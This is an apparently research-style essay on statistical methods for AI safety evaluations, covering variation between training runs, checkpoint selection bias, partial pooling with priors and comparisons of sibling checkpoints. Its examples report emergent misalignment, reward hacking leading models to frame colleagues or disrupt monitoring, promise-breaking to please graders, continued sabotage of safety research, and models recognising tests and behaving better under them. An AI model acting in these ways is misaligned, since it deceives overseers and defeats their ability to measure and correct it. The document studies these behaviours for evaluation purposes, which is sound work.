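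One remedy is to count a run as passing only if the 95% upper bound on its own rate is below the bar. A truly failing run then passes at most 5% of the time, so the probability that a run produces a failing model is at most U/0.95. In the earlier test of ten checkpoints on 100 tasks each, a checkpoint would pass only if it had at most one deletion. Two good checkpoints had two deletions each, so they would fail along with the bad one, raising the bound from 34% to 58%. With 1,000 tasks per run, a good checkpoint would have about ten deletions, and any checkpoint with up to 38 would pass.

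Evaluators can also reduce such errors by retesting runs on new tasks, provided they retest every run near the bar. Retesting only the failures would turn some real failures into passes and would miss bad runs that passed by luck. When Jordan trained his image classifiers only briefly, the runs that did well on one half of the photographs also tended to do well on the other half, which was not true of fully trained classifiers. Differences between briefly fine-tuned models may therefore be more likely to show up again on new tasks.

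Sampling error can also make a run look better than it is. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules. They looked for runs that had learned the advice at least as well as another run but behaved better on unrelated questions. The largest such advantage shrank steadily as they used more evaluation samples, so much of it was probably noise.

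### Does misbehaviour vary in the same way?

Choi and colleagues counted failures at a task, but a model can do its task well and still misbehave. One test case is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour. Researchers first reported it in 2025, when GPT-4o, fine-tuned to write insecure code, expressed a willingness to harm people in answers to unrelated questions.

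In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They fine-tuned each open model on insecure code and separately on secure code, with two seeds. Each resulting model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They measured emergent misalignment by how much lower the insecure-code model scored than the secure-code model.

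GPT-4o showed the effect. Among the open models, two showed a significant effect with both seeds, three with only one seed, and six with neither. The twelfth had results for only one seed, which showed no effect. The results for six of the models were:

| Model | First seed | Second seed | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
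| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) | Inconsistent |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | None |

A result that is significant with one seed and not with the other does not show that the seeds differ. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the p-values imply standard errors of about 1, so the gap of 0.95 between the seeds could easily arise by chance. The clearest gap that can be calculated this way is for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (p of about 0.005), which the paper classes as showing no effect. However, at least one of eleven models would show a gap that large by chance about one time in twenty.

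Across the 11 models with two seeds, differences between models account for about 84% of the variance in the measured effect, and differences between seeds, which include sampling noise, account for the other 16%. Without DeepSeek-V3.1, the most affected model, the shares are 72% and 28%. The effect tended to be larger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 across all 13 models, but Schreiber and Goldstein warn that the two largest effects could account for this correlation.

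Each model is the starting point of a different recipe with its own failure probability, so "2 of 12 models" does not mean that a training run has a 17% chance of going wrong. For a model that showed no effect with either seed, the 90% upper bound on that probability is 68%, because there were only two runs. The training data also matter. Insecure code produced the effect in 7 of 23 combinations of model and seed, and reckless medical advice produced it in all 12 models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

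Seeds may still matter for preventing misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned, so stopping training early often avoided the misalignment. For Qwen3-235B, the last snapshot without a significant effect came at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. A developer who chose step 24 after testing only the first seed could get a misaligned model from the second.

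The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce a different route to emergent misalignment. Anthropic had reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning became misaligned in other situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), repeated the experiment with four open models. In one version, they first fine-tuned the models on documents that describe the cheats, then ran reinforcement learning with two seeds per model. Both Olmo models learned to cheat and both GPT-OSS models did not. The Olmo models' misbehaviour varied considerably between tests and seeds:

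| Model and seed | Frames a colleague | Disrupts monitoring | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

The averages barely differ between seeds, but the rate at which Olmo 7B framed a colleague differs by 26 points. The percentages are round numbers, so each probably comes from about 100 samples. If so, chance would very rarely produce a gap that large, but it could easily explain the differences in the monitoring results. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* similarly reports that fine-tuned models can have the same overall misalignment rate but misbehave in entirely different ways. An evaluator should set a limit on the rate of each serious behaviour, because a run can pass on the average and still fail badly on one of them.

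Golechha and colleagues picked each snapshot by hand, just after cheating peaked, which may explain some of the gap between seeds. The inconsistency with Anthropic's result is even harder to attribute to chance in training, because the institute tested different recipes, with different models and training environments, and used a stricter judge.

Neither study has enough runs per recipe to show whether misbehaviour rates form two groups, as the accuracy scores did. Suppose the failure threshold for Olmo 7B were framing a colleague in 50% of samples. One of the two seeds would fail, and the 90% upper bound on the probability that the recipe produces a failing model would be 95%.

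## When the two estimates disagree, and how to combine them

### Repeated runs that agree

The two estimates sometimes agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores it during training. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then measured how differently the copies behaved. Each rate in their main results comes from a single fine-tune, so they repeated one setting five times to see how much the rate depends on the run.

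The repeated setting used gpt-oss-20b, an open model, and measured how often it wrote Python code in one style instead of another. Each of the five training runs drew its documents afresh from the same pool, and each resulting model gave 200 to 245 usable samples. The five rates ranged from 82% to 88% partway through training and from 82% to 86% at the end, and their 95% intervals overlapped at both points. A single training run would have given much the same estimate as all five.

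Sampling noise alone could explain the spread. If we drew 220 samples from each of five models with the same true rate of 84%, the highest and lowest measured rates would differ by about 6 points on average. But five runs are too few to rule out occasional runs that behave quite differently. By the bound for failing runs, they could make up as much as 37% of this recipe's runs, at 90% confidence.

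Højmark and colleagues caution that they repeated only one setting, on one model, with an earlier version of their training recipe. Any two runs also shared about 81% to 84% of their documents, so they treat the spread between runs as a lower bound on what independent draws would give. But they chose this setting because it had varied the most in earlier exploratory work. They conclude that one fine-tune gives a reasonable estimate in settings like this, where the effects they report are typically 30 to 60 points. The same evidence would not support a claim about a 3-point effect.

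Other behaviours vary much more. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained agents with two different rewards, using three seeds for each, and measured each agent's "dependence gap". The gaps were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 with the first reward, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 with the second. Every run's result was statistically significant by its own controls, yet the gap with the first reward changed sign between seeds. When each run counts as one observation, the two rewards' average gaps differ by about one standard error, so these runs can't show which reward produces the larger gap.

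### Finding the cause of a gap

The two estimates normally disagree for the coding agent. None of its checkpoints has the recipe's mean rate, so even a perfect measurement of one checkpoint would differ from the mean. Measurement errors can also produce similar gaps, so an evaluator should rule them out before concluding that a checkpoint is unusual.

| Step | Possible cause | What it looks like in the data |
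|---|---|---|
| 1 | The prompts, settings, judge or weights differ | The gap closes when the evaluator tests both sides under one set-up |
| 2 | Sampling noise | The gap is within about two standard errors, and usually shrinks with more samples |
| 3 | A training trend | Rates rise or fall in order of training, and the gap is largest for the oldest snapshots |
| 4 | Selection | The chosen checkpoint loses much of its lead on new prompts, while the others stay about the same on average |
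| 5 | The checkpoint is unusual for its recipe | The gap stays about the same size on new prompts, and new runs of the recipe rarely reproduce it |

The order matters because a mismatch in step 1 can look like any of the other causes. The first two checks also take little work, but confirming the last one may require more training runs.

### Check that the measurements match

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) reports that a small search agent answered about 30.8% of questions correctly in one test with 500 questions per dataset. In a later test of the same size, the same agent averaged about 23.1%. Sampling would rarely produce a gap that large. Verma lists several differences between the tests that could be responsible, including the question file, the description of the search tool, the program that extracts answers and the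 folder that held the checkpoint. He has not determined which one caused the gap, and he avoids basing any claim on either average.

Two reports can use the same model name for different weights. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, an early internal checkpoint and a much stronger one from April. Two published scores for "Mythos Preview" may therefore come from different checkpoints.

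The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took precautions against such mismatches when it compared Claude Opus 5 with four earlier Claude models. It ran all five models at temperature 1 with the same reasoning setting and no external safeguards, and it reran its tests of the four earlier models on their released checkpoints. The Opus 5 checkpoint was a pre-release version, so its results could differ from those of the final model. Anthropic reproduces AISI's results in the Opus 5 system card.

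An evaluator who finds a mismatch should change one factor at a time. The judge is a good first choice because running one judge over the saved outputs from both tests requires no new samples. If this closes the gap, the difference between judges caused it. If the gap remains, the next step is to run both checkpoints on the same prompts with the same settings.

### Compare the gap with sampling noise

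If the two measured rates come from separate samples, the standard error of the gap is

SE(gap) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two rates. A gap of less than about two of these standard errors could easily be chance. With very few samples, this approximation is poor, and an exact test is better.

AISI, for example, tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network exercise. The earlier checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, 2026), and the newer one finished it in 6 of 10 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026). This doubling sounds like a large improvement.

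Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. There were 9 successes in 20 attempts. If we divide the 20 attempts at random into two groups of ten, the successes split 3 and 6, or more unevenly, in 37% of cases, so p is about 0.37. These counts alone are not enough to show that the checkpoints differ.

These results can't show that the checkpoints are equally good either. The exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from 7% to 65% for the earlier checkpoint and from 26% to 88% for the newer one. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

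AISI's conclusion that the newer checkpoint is stronger does not depend on these counts alone. The newer checkpoint also finished a second exercise in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier one had not finished. This extra evidence is weak by itself. Fisher's test gives p = 0.21, assuming the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts. AISI also records how far each attempt gets, and comparing the checkpoints' average progress would use more of the data than counting finishes does.

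### Look for a training trend

If the sibling checkpoints (others from the same recipe) come from different points in training, a trend may explain why the candidate differs from their average. In a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, Højmark and colleagues found a strong trend in how often checkpoints broke an explicit promise in order to complete a coding task.

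| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the documents say the grader rewards task completion | Promises broken when they say it rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 samples, so the change from 16 to 78 points is about 14 times its standard error. Each rate also comes from a single fine-tuning run. If o3 resembles the smaller model in this respect, the five repeated runs suggest that differences between fine-tuning runs would add only a few points of variation.

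Averaging the two checkpoints gives a difference of 47 points, which doesn't describe either of them. An evaluator who compared the late checkpoint with this average might call it unusually sensitive to the grader, when it is only further along in training. Two checkpoints are too few to establish a trend, but Højmark and colleagues also tested intermediate checkpoints on 14 coding evaluations and found that the average tendency to side with the grader rose over the run. The tendency to side with either party changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, which suggests that the model had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

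The evaluator should compare the candidate with siblings at the same point in training, which removes any trend from the comparison. If there are only snapshots of one run, the best option is to compare the candidate's rate with the rate predicted by a line fitted to the earlier snapshots.

### Look for selection

Developers often test several checkpoints and keep the one with the best result. That checkpoint will usually do worse on fresh tests, because its result was probably partly luck.

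Choosing the agent with the lowest measured rate can make that rate a large underestimate. If ten coding agents all delete files in 3% of tasks and an evaluator tests each one on 100 tasks, the lowest measured rate will average about 0.7%, but the chosen agent's rate on new tasks will still average 3%. The error comes from using the same results both to choose the agent and to estimate its rate, and it occurs even when every test is run correctly.

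Selection does help when the checkpoints really differ. With the recipe that produces one bad checkpoint in ten, a developer who picks the agent with the fewest deletions in 100 tasks will almost always avoid a bad one. If measured rates follow a bell curve, the share of a checkpoint's apparent lead over the average that should survive on new prompts is

B/(B + sampling variance)

For that recipe, with 100 tasks per checkpoint, this is 0.0036/(0.0036 + 0.000255), or 93%. For the recipe whose checkpoints all have the same rate, B is zero, so none of the lead remains.

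Verma's search agent is an example of this problem. He initially chose checkpoints by their scores on about 36 questions per dataset, and the best version reached 66.7% on one dataset and 41.7% on another. On 500 questions per dataset, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, which is 11 and 7 points lower. With only 36 questions, the standard error is about 8 points, so drops of this size would not be surprising even without selection, but selection made a drop more likely than a rise. Differences in set-up may also have contributed, since Verma's two larger tests disagree.

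Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) made a more controlled measurement in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They took 75 completed fine-tuning runs, each with between 10 and 31 saved checkpoints, and split the test questions into two halves. In each run they picked the checkpoint that scored best on one half, then compared it with the run's final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was ahead by 1.33 points on the half used to pick it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half (95% interval from −0.22 to 0.34). They repeated this with 200 different splits for each run, so the result does not depend on a single split.

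When Chang, Zhang and Wu picked checkpoints by accuracy on a separate question set, increasing that set from 32 to just over 300 questions raised test accuracy by 0.32 points. Even then, they could not show that the chosen checkpoints beat the final ones. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss was worse than keeping the final one.

The evaluator can avoid this problem by using one set of prompts to choose a checkpoint and a new set to estimate its rate. To check whether selection caused a gap, the evaluator should also retest the sibling checkpoints on the new prompts. If only the chosen checkpoint gets worse, selection is the likely cause. If they all get worse by a similar amount, the new prompts are probably harder.

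Selection can also affect the siblings. If a developer deletes the checkpoints from failed runs, the surviving siblings' average rate will be lower than the recipe's, and an ordinary candidate may look bad by comparison.

### Conclude that the checkpoint is unusual

A gap that remains after these four checks is probably a real difference between the candidate and its siblings. How unusual the candidate is depends on the number of siblings. If the candidate and K siblings all come from independent runs of one recipe, each is equally likely to have the highest true rate, so the candidate has a 1/(K + 1) chance of having it.

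An evaluator who measures a rate of 21% for the candidate and about 1% for each of its ten siblings can be almost certain that the candidate is worse than they are. But an ordinary draw from the recipe would be the worst of the eleven 1 time in 11, or 9% of the time, so the candidate's rank alone is weak evidence that the developer made it differently. Getting this probability down to 5% takes 19 siblings. The size of the gap can add evidence, but only if the evaluator assumes something about how rates vary between runs, and the usual assumption of a bell curve would not hold for the coding agent's recipe.

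If the gap is real, neither estimate is wrong, and which one to use depends on the decision. An unusually bad candidate is also a reason to look for undocumented differences, such as a changed software version or data file. If several new runs with the suspected change also have high rates, the candidate came from a different recipe.

A checkpoint whose average failure rate matches the average across checkpoints can still be atypical, because models from different pretraining runs can have similar failure rates but fail on different prompts. An evaluator who cares about which tasks go wrong should compare the rates separately for each type of task.

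### Using siblings to estimate a candidate's rate

Results from siblings, meaning other models trained with the same recipe, can improve an estimate for a candidate that has had little testing. Suppose a new coding agent completes 20 tasks without a deletion, and the evaluator has already tested ten of its siblings. The siblings' results show what deletion rates the recipe tends to produce.

Partial pooling combines the two sources of information. In the two-level model, with n samples from the candidate, the simplest version is

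pooled rate = w × candidate's measured rate + (1 − w) × siblings' mean rate

w = n/(n + n₀), with n₀ = μ(1 − μ)/B − 1

The siblings' results count as much as n₀ samples from the candidate. As variation among siblings increases, B grows and n₀ shrinks, so most of the weight shifts from the siblings' mean to the candidate's own results.

This formula comes from a beta distribution, a standard choice for describing an unknown probability. An evaluator uses it as a prior, meaning a description of which rates are plausible before seeing the candidate's results. The beta distribution has two parameters, α = μn₀ and β = (1 − μ)n₀, and after k events in n samples the estimate is

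(α + k)/(n₀ + n)

For the coding agent's recipe, μ is 0.03 and B is 0.0036, so n₀ is 7.1 and α is 0.21. With no deletions in 20 tasks, the estimate is 0.21/27.1, or about 0.8%. With none in 1,000 tasks, it is 0.21/1,007, or about 0.02%, and the candidate's own samples have more than 99% of the weight.

Here the siblings add only about as much information as seven more tasks would, so training ten more models for this purpose would be wasteful if the evaluator could give the candidate those tasks instead. Pooling is useful when the siblings already exist, when samples from the candidate are very expensive, or when siblings vary so little that n₀ is large. With an intraclass correlation of 0.001, for example, n₀ is 999.

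### Why the choice of prior matters

A beta distribution with the right mean and variance can still have the wrong shape. The coding agent's recipe produces two groups of checkpoints, so another possible prior gives the candidate a 90% chance of having a rate of 1% and a 10% chance of having a rate of 21%. After 20 clean tasks, the chance that the candidate is bad is

0.1 × 0.79²⁰ / (0.1 × 0.79²⁰ + 0.9 × 0.99²⁰) = 0.12%

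and the estimated rate is 1% + 0.12% × 20 points, or about 1.0%.

An evaluator with no information from siblings might use a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. Højmark and colleagues use one for their rates, mainly to avoid infinite values when a model always or never shows a behaviour. The estimate is then (k + 1)/(n + 2). The three priors give very different answers for some results:

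| Candidate's results | Measured rate | Flat prior | Beta prior | Two-group prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 deletions in 20 tasks | 0% | 4.5% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 9.1% | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| 3 in 20 | 15% | 18.2% | 11.9% | 20.1% |
| 0 in 1,000 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.02% | 1.0% |

Under the two-group prior, one deletion in 20 tasks looks like bad luck with a good checkpoint, but three mean the checkpoint is almost certainly bad. The beta prior allows rates between those of good and bad checkpoints, so its estimate rises steadily with the number of deletions.

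The risks can also differ when the estimates are similar. After 20 clean tasks, the beta and two-group estimates are close, at 0.8% and 1.0%. But the chance that the candidate's true rate exceeds a limit of 5% is about 3% with the beta prior and 0.12% with the two-group prior. A developer who will tolerate only a 1% chance of releasing a failing checkpoint would need more testing with the beta prior but not with the two-group prior.

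The last row of the table shows that more data doesn't always make priors agree. The two-group prior allows only two rates, so its estimate can't fall below 1%. If that prior were right, a checkpoint from this recipe would complete 1,000 tasks without a deletion only about four times in 100,000. An evaluator who sees this result should conclude that the candidate belongs to neither group and stop using that prior.

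The beta prior handles this result better but describes the recipe badly. It implies that about a third of checkpoints would complete 1,000 tasks without a deletion. When sibling checkpoints fall into groups, a sensible compromise is a prior with two groups that each cover a range of rates. It also helps to report the estimate under more than one prior, so readers can see how much it depends on the choice of prior.

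Estimating the prior from only a few siblings is also risky. Ten runs of the coding agent's recipe often include no bad checkpoint, so the estimate of B may be zero. That makes n₀ infinite, so the formula gives the siblings' mean of about 1% however often the candidate deletes files. An evaluator should never let the siblings' mean override a candidate's bad results in this way. One safeguard is to repeat the calculation with the largest B that fits the siblings' results.

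### When siblings are too different to use

Pooling assumes that, before testing, the evaluator has no reason to expect the candidate's rate to be higher or lower than its siblings'. This assumption fails if the candidate had an extra training stage, or if the siblings are earlier snapshots from a run in which the rate was rising or falling. It also fails if the evaluator chose the candidate because of its results on the same test. The data used to set the prior should exclude the candidate's own results, which would otherwise count twice.

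Models from the same company can differ too much for their rates to be combined. AISI gave Claude models a record in which they had already begun sabotaging AI safety research, and tested whether they would continue. Opus 5 continued in 2 of 1,482 samples, or 0.1%. The rate was 0.8% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, 1.7% for Mythos Preview and 13.6% for Mythos 5.

The four earlier models have a mean rate of 4.2%. If an evaluator had fitted a beta prior to their rates and then seen 20 samples from Opus 5, none showing the behaviour, the estimate would have been about 1.3%, roughly ten times the rate in the full test. With all 1,482 samples, the same prior gives 0.16%, which is close to the measured rate. The prior affects the estimate most when there are few direct samples, which is also when the evaluator is least able to tell that the prior is wrong.

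Before testing the candidate, the evaluator can use the siblings' results to predict a range for the candidate's result. If the result falls far outside that range, the evaluator should report the candidate's rate without pooling and look for a reason. A result inside the range is only weak support for pooling, because the result of a 20-task test will be consistent with almost any prior.

### An error that both methods share

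Repeated sampling and comparisons between checkpoints both rely on models behaving in the test as they do in real use. If every checkpoint behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured rates can all be similar and too low.

For example, ten coding agents might never delete files when they take a task for a test, and do so in 5% of other tasks. If they take 80% of test tasks and 10% of real tasks for tests, the rates are

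in the test: 0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 5% = 1%

in real use: 0.1 × 0% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.5%

All ten agents would have a measured rate of about 1%. The between-checkpoint variance would be close to zero, and more samples or more training runs would only narrow the interval around that incorrect estimate.

Current models can often tell tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records of models at work came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. An ability this widespread is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, so siblings will probably share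 it.

This experiment measured what models can do when asked, but not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. The real records came from public sources, so they may not resemble any one company's traffic.

AISI showed the five Claude models it tested pairs of real records and artificial copies of them. Opus 5 picked out the real one 95% of the time, and the other four models did so between 72% and 88% of the time. Yet Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in only 9.8% of the main scenarios, which AISI had used new methods to make more realistic. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore poor evidence that it has not noticed one. AISI says it cannot be confident that good results in its tests represent behaviour in real use.

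Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's wishes and the user's as a test and wrote the code that the user wanted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal activations to weaken its response to being tested, and its outputs became more like those it gives in real use. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

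If checkpoints differ in how well they recognise tests, their measured rates may differ even when they behave equally badly in real use. The checkpoint with the highest measured rate may just be the worst at recognising tests. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest rate would then favour one that recognises tests well.

To look for this error, the evaluator has to compare situations instead of checkpoints. The evaluator can rerun tasks from real use in a closed environment and see whether the rate differs from the rate on artificial tasks of the same kind, or monitor a released model and compare its rate with the test's prediction. The first method works only if the model can't tell the rerun from the original, and AISI's result with artificial copies suggests that this is getting harder to ensure. The second avoids that problem but can't inform the decision to release the model.
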